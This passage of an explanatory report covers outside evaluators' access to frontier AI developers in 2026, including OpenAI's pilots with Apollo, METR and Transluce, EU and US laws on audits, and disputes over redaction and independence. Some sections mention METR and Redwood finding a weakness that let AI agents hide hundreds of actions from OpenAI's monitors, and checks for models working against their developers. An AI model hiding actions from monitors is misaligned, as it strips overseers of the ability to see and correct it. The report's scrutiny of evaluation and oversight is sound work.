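Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and keeping the final say over much of what assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Transluce has no such dispute with OpenAI and wants to continue the work, but it also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

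Two of the dismissed researchers have described how OpenAI treated outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, thinks the company now wants to withdraw quietly from an "awkward overpromise". Both have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but they were in a position to know how it dealt with evaluators.

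OpenAI says no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the access is deep and includes some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

As OpenAI says, its assessors now get much more access than METR did in June. They get intervention records and checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which an API connection would not have provided. The planned second assessment by Transluce also supports OpenAI's claim that access will deepen.

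The lack of standards is a weaker defence. It may explain why the four agreements differ, but Anthropic had no more of a standard to follow when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. Altman also made his promise without waiting for a standard. Some groundwork exists in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its pilot.

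### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. According to Infobae, Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while talks were ongoing.

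The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages, and Apollo planned one report on what training encouraged and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may have meant access to a single run as a starting point for the first report, while Meinke evidently understood it as a limit on the whole assessment. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

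If the limit stands, Apollo could test only parts of the claims it set out to assess. It could check whether the rewards in that run encouraged a model to work against its developers, but could not rule out that another stage of training had done so. Apollo would also learn little from training transcripts about what models did when OpenAI's own staff used them for everyday work, unless OpenAI supplied records of that use as well.

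Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems pursue their creators' goals. Nightingale predicts in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would embarrass OpenAI, but it would be more honest than a reassuring report based on a fraction of the evidence.

METR's first assessment also covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. From Chen's description, Apollo seems to have been offered the same one. Two teams looking at the same run can check each other's findings, but they cover less of OpenAI's work than they would by assessing different runs.

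Apollo did not announce when its four months would begin. More than two weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, the two organisations were still arguing over what Apollo could see. If the four months have already begun, the negotiations are using up time that Apollo needs for the assessment.

### The arrangements compared

A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

| Arrangement | Duration | Staff | Place | Systems and information reached | Withheld or out of scope |
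|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | — | Two lead researchers; one red-teamer at Anthropic | Partly inside Anthropic | Internal models and non-public information at four developers | — |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days over three visits | Three | OpenAI's premises | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought | Events outside the agreed dates; OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
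| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | — | Six | Anthropic's offices | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams; conversations with staff | Customer data, protected legal exchanges, model architecture in most cases |
| Accenture at Anthropic, agreed September 2026 | No known start date | — | Inside Anthropic | Models and safeguards | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months | Six | Inside OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitors, approved staff; extent in dispute | Internal Slack; anything OpenAI deems infeasible or unsafe to share, or intellectual property |
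| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | — | — | Inside OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Internal Slack; other training runs in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI's premises | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | Internal Slack; other models and tests unless OpenAI agrees |
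| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | — | — | Inside OpenAI | Models' internals and training runs | Internal Slack |

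## Does any law give an evaluator a right of access?

Each of these arrangements began when a developer invited an evaluator in. If Larkfield wrote to a developer it had never worked with and asked to test an unreleased model, the developer could refuse. As of December 2026, no AI law in the EU or the United States appears to change that, although several let somebody inspect a developer.

Press reports tend to confuse three things. A regulator's power to inspect lets officials order a company to show them something. A duty to hire an auditor requires the company to pay an outsider, who sees whatever the law and the contract allow. A right of access would let an evaluator such as Larkfield ask for entry without being chosen by the developer, and appeal to someone else if the developer refused.

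Company accounts work in a similar way. Tax officials can demand to see a company's books, and a large company usually has to pay an auditor to check them. But an accountancy firm that the company didn't hire has no right to see the books, and Larkfield is in the same position.

### The EU's power to inspect

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

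Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has to give reasons for its request and set a deadline.

This power has applied since 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act for those models.

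An API gives black-box access, and "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover activations or weights, though the Act names neither. The Commission can also demand documents and information under a separate article.

An outside evaluator can use this power only if the Commission appoints them as an independent expert to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. If it appointed Tomasz, he could examine the model to answer the Commission's questions, and his access would end with the appointment. Larkfield can't start such an evaluation itself. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can send the office a formal alert about a model, so persuading a panel member might be Larkfield's best way to prompt an evaluation.

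The power may also come too late for the models evaluators most want to see. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. So it is unclear whether the Office could demand an unreleased checkpoint, and its case would probably be weaker for a model the developer never meant to sell.

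### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to do so. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

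Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. They can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

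The exception for a failed search could matter in a field of a few dozen organisations. But 20 business days is four weeks, so a developer that starts looking three weeks before a release would struggle to use it.

After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they may not train on an evaluator's prompts or results without permission.

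The Code also bars signatories from suing these evaluators or cutting off their accounts because of their tests or published findings. This protection applies only if the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and if they follow the developer's policy for disclosing weaknesses.

This is the closest existing AI rules come to giving evaluators their own right of access. Larkfield can read a developer's criteria, apply, and expect free access if accepted. But the developer judges the application, and the Code gives a rejected applicant no appeal. The Code is also vague about how many evaluators and how much access are enough. Larkfield could complain to the AI Office, which would then decide whether to act.

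### Illinois and the hired auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each qualifying company to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the section's rules, mainly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does about them.

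The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying.

Suppose Larkfield wins one of these contracts. In its framework, the developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before using it widely inside the company. Tomasz could ask for the test plan, the results and the record of who approved the model's use. These are clearly materials, and he needs them to check whether the developer kept its promise.

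It is less clear that Tomasz could insist on querying the model himself. The Act doesn't define "materials" or mention systems or staff. Tomasz could argue that he can't judge a test without repeating part of it. The developer could reply that the audit concerns whether it ran the test it promised, which the records show. The developer's reading seems more natural if it simply promised to run a test, while Tomasz's seems more natural if it promised a thorough test.

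The developer also writes the framework. Illinois requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. But the developer largely decides what the framework says about each subject. If the framework is vague, an auditor checking it may have little reason to ask for much access.

DLA Piper describes the Act's audit provisions as the part delayed until 2028, but under the enacted text the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The first auditors may therefore have only a few months of compliance to examine.

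Breaching the Act carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company large enough to fall under the Act, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says private parties can't sue under the Illinois, New York or California laws. If a developer denies an auditor access, the auditor can say so in its report, which must cover the information it reviewed. It can also tell the attorney general, or rely on whatever its contract provides.

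An Illinois auditor may see more than the state that required the audit. The developer sends officials a redacted copy of the report and must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see that full version. The Act does exempt unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain some.

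The Act's definition of deployment helps evaluators a little, because it doesn't include letting an outsider use a model mainly to evaluate it. A developer can therefore share an unreleased model with Larkfield without first publishing the report that Illinois requires at deployment.

### New York and California

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Illinois law, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState reports that advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both states, but it was dropped.

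Neither New York nor California can fine a developer for turning an evaluator away, because neither state's law requires developers to give evaluators access. For violations of what the laws do require, New York's maximum fines match those in Illinois, and California's are $1 million per violation. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. These disclosures still have some value, since customers and journalists can compare developers' answers.

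California went further on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate the people who carry out audits and don't require any developer to have one, although some headlines suggested they did.

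California's AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" credentialed by the state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may perform a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Once registered, an evaluator like Larkfield could sell these audits in California, but no developer would have to buy one or open its systems.

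On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year. It also includes a proposal, so far just for experts to consider, to place verification organisations on site at frontier developers. This would be a large step towards access if the state made it compulsory.

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The law may let some auditors see how a chatbot responds to children, but it has little to do with testing a frontier model for sabotage or biological risk before release.

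### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest access terms in the United States are in a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose two separate duties to hire outsiders. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary". Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois law almost word for word, but it adds "personnel" and "systems". These additions would settle Tomasz's argument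 with the developer by letting him question staff and, if the audit reasonably needed it, use the model.

A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough, including for models that only employees use. This verifier could criticise a weak framework even if the company had followed it perfectly.

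The verifier's access terms are stronger too:

- The developer would have to provide unredacted material and access to staff and systems on request.
- Its security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which it would send to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

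A developer that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of refusal would count as a new violation. The verifier couldn't collect the fine or sue for access under these provisions, but it could refer the refusal to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who had opted in.

The bill would still impose a duty to hire a verifier, and the developer would choose among licensed ones. Its section on verifiers doesn't prohibit a developer from replacing one that asks difficult questions, though later regulations might. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident, which would make it harder for a developer to seek out a lenient verifier.

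If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to get their first compliance audit. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to write its licensing rules. If it finished the rules and licensed the first verifier on that date, the largest developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one.

The bill could also have weakened state law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) states that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, and names the Illinois, New York and California laws as targets. Illinois might then have lost its audit requirement before any audit took place.

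Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her 19 November outline would let more protective state laws survive, but she has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any version that hasn't passed before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both houses.

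Illinois allows a company to comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, as long as that law requires comparable audits. A federal law therefore wouldn't necessarily mean two audits for each developer.

### Testing by the US government

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A month earlier, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, early access to their models for national security checks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

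The order gives private evaluators no access, and the public can't tell how much it gives officials. Forlini reported on 4 August that the White House planned to share the rules for these reviews only with selected companies (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Semafor reported that companies outside that group might not volunteer because they know too little about the process (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

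Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. National security may justify hiding particular test questions, but it is hard to see why it would require hiding what kind of access officials can request, when the EU sets out what its own officials can request in a public law.

### The White House accord

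On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Under it, a company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and has a committee of its board oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

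As Reuters points out, the accord doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work. A company could show an evaluator a slide presentation one afternoon and claim to have kept its word, or it could give the evaluator six months with the training records. The accord doesn't indicate which the signatories intended.

A vague public promise can still have some effect. OpenAI presented its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, and critics can hold the company to that. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

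For now, evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for broad access to developers, among other conditions.

### How the EU lets researchers into online platforms

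The EU has already created a right of access for outsiders in another field. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, academics and some non-profit researchers can study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, using internal data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, explain why they need the particular data, show that they can keep it secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it names them a "vetted researcher" and orders the platform to provide the data by a set date.

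The platform has 15 days to object. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

| | Digital Services Act | EU Code of Practice for AI | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider? | A regulator, using criteria in the law | The developer, using criteria it publishes | The developer |
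| Who decides what the outsider needs? | The regulator | Mostly the developer | The Act sets a standard but names nobody to apply it |
| How long does the company have to object? | 15 days | No set time | No set time |
| What can it do about trade secrets? | Propose other data or another form of access | Choose the form of access and set security conditions | Restrict copying, notes and where the auditor works |
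| Who settles a dispute? | The regulator, within 15 days | No procedure for evaluators | No special procedure; the attorney general can sue |

The AI rules don't settle most of the questions that this procedure does. None of them ranks kinds of access as Charnock and colleagues do, so an auditor with a legal right to access "systems" may still have to argue about whether that means querying an endpoint or reading the model's activations.

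The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the platform law. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Another part of Article 40 lets researchers request this data directly from a platform.

Copying this procedure would not be enough for AI evaluators. A platform can often meet a request by providing a dataset, but an evaluator may need a working model for weeks, a good deal of computing power and someone to explain the results. A regulator would also have to judge whether an applicant can safely handle a model that lacks safeguards, which is harder than judging whether a university can protect a set of posts.

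The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, but researchers couldn't use its procedure for requesting internal data until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's rules on how to apply for access took effect.

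## Who decides what an evaluator may publish, and who may evaluate?

Without a legal right of access, an evaluator depends on a contract that the developer can end. Suppose the auditing firm Larkfield earns $2 million a year, $600,000 of it from one developer, and its evaluator Tomasz finds that this developer's monitors miss a third of the sabotage he plants. The developer chose Larkfield from several candidates and approved Tomasz by name. It can read his report before anyone else and ask him to cut passages. If it hires another firm next spring, Larkfield would lose 30% of its income and all its access to the developer's models.

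This can affect what Tomasz writes even if the developer never threatens him. METR and Redwood Research felt a similar pressure when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, although METR took no payment for the work. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

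Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's two new laws on AI auditors, also points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. A state register of auditors may keep out incompetent ones, but the developer would still choose which registered auditor to hire.

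### The talks of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies still held this position on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

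The companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

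Anthropic's reply concedes a good deal. A right to approve reports is editorial control, and it would apply to the evaluators least able to contest it. A company might reasonably want to check a newcomer's report for errors, but a right to comment would be enough for that.

Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without its consent. Most companies put such a clause in their contracts with suppliers, but it can restrict an evaluator more than other suppliers because the confidential information may be the evidence for the evaluator's main conclusion.

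Some of the proposed restrictions had a precedent. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Both researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. An escort protects secrets, but with a colleague present, an engineer may be less willing to admit doubts about one of the company's tests.

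A ban on working at two developers would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would shut out evaluators who compare developers, and there are already few evaluators. The stricter version evidently did not become the rule, because METR had staff at Anthropic when OpenAI announced an agreement with METR in November.

### What developers have redacted

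In July and August, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently, contrary to what OpenAI described to Reuters as its standard practice. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

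METR had more freedom in its study of four developers, published in May. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that it removed some interesting details supporting its main claims without saying so in the text.

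The heaviest known redactions are in a report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. METR had spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how quickly the company was improving its models. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's admission that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

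Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

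His second reason is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. But it also justifies withholding exactly what the company would want to withhold for commercial reasons, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers have to trust either METR's judgement or Anthropic's. A second evaluator could help by reading the full version and publishing a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without giving anyone the roadmap.

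### What Apollo and Transluce may publish

Apollo described the publication terms of its work at OpenAI in an announcement, which thezvi quotes, and Transluce published the terms of its own pilot there. A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
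| What the evaluator may reveal about limits | Questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Access it asked for and didn't get, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Information from employees | Publishable only with OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence | — |
| Results on internal-only models | — | Not publishable |
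| Who gets the unredacted findings | — | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The terms describe OpenAI as "requesting" redactions, which could mean that the evaluator is free to refuse. Transluce can appeal as far as the board committee, but its announcement doesn't explain who makes the final decision if the dispute continues.

An attestation is a formal confirmation by OpenAI that something an employee said is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can't publish the engineer's statement unless OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a two-day gap in the monitor's records and publish what it finds. If it can't get those records, it may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

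Attestation helps readers because it puts the company on record, which an informal remark does not. It is weakest in the last case, where readers would learn that something was missing but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more restrictive. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on a released model and badly on an internal one, the public report could include only the good result. Transluce could add that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, and the committee would get the full findings. Outsiders would still know least about the models that only OpenAI's staff can use, and they can't test those models independently.

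*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit the same day, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. A fixed deadline would prevent slow repairs from blocking publication permanently.

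### The open letter and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, set out what it thinks evaluators should insist on in an open letter of 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
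- Developers embed several evaluators with different expertise, who may publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can talk to the company's board unfiltered, and redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, in court or otherwise, and funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
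- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can speak candidly with relevant staff one to one.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the chief executive of Transluce, all in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced a pilot that doesn't meet all the letter's conditions. The pilot's route to the board committee fits the third condition, but its ban on results about internal-only models doesn't, and its limited access doesn't meet the fifth. Transluce may well have judged that a limited pilot was better than none. Its choice suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power, even when more than 200 researchers have agreed on the same minimum conditions.

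The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard, as an example of terms that developers and evaluators could adopt. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the standard covers independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it. For each evaluation, the evaluator fills in a checklist of conditions, including that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use the standard.

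Evaluators therefore wrote the rules by which they declare themselves independent. KPBS reports that the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. Professions often start this way, and nobody else had written any rules. But outsiders have good reason to look for gaps in the ones the evaluators wrote.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Joe Bak-Coleman did so in two blog posts. The second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), compares the standard's rules on conflicts of interest with those of medical and scientific journals.

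AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had previously worked for OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this. One evaluator on METR's November report on Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered no to the AEF-1 question.

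Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures section. To its credit, METR reported them there even though the checklist question didn't require it, but a less scrupulous evaluator could omit such talks and still fill in the checklist correctly. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take almost no effort. It also wouldn't shrink the small pool of qualified people, because disclosing a past job doesn't disqualify anyone.

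The rule on control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is now an assessor at OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. He accepts that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The open letter is stricter because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company. Goodfire also has a possible conflict of interest in OpenAI's favor. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

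Bak-Coleman also objects that no specific question would reveal that an evaluator had given his shares in the developer to his sister. This point seems weaker, because an evaluator who took the general duty to disclose potential conflicts seriously would report the gift. His complaint that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access is stronger, because disclosing that pressure doesn't remove it. METR and Redwood describe the same pressure in their account of the Hugging Face report.

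After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He criticised it in his second post, which appeared only on 3 December, so the Forum has had little time to answer his specific points.

### Who pays the evaluator

A developer that pays for its own evaluation can stop paying, as happened with Larkfield. Some non-profits avoid this risk by refusing fees. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either.

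Developers also give METR free use of their models, which is worth money. METR needs the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew free use, METR would lose a resource for that other work along with the ability to test the developer's models.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to the organisations that evaluate those companies. He also finds that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He then borrows a test from METR's own policy, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment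 materially less.

Many people would probably trust an evaluator somewhat less if its major donors had large AI holdings. But a donor who supports a charity has less control over an evaluator than a company that can cancel its contract, and METR's reports on rogue deployments and on OpenAI's monitoring don't look like the work of a captured organisation. Still, readers can't tell from those reports what METR chose not to investigate. Disclosing major donors' large AI holdings would let readers judge for themselves.

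The open letter asks for funding that continues after an unwelcome report but doesn't specify a source. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* takes the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection bodies, as its model and urges the industry to create trusted institutions before the first disaster. A common fund is one possible source of money. If six developers paid equal shares and an independent board chose the evaluators, a developer angry about a report could withdraw only a sixth of the money. It could still refuse the evaluator access, so the fund would work only if access didn't depend on that developer's goodwill.

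### The dismissals at OpenAI

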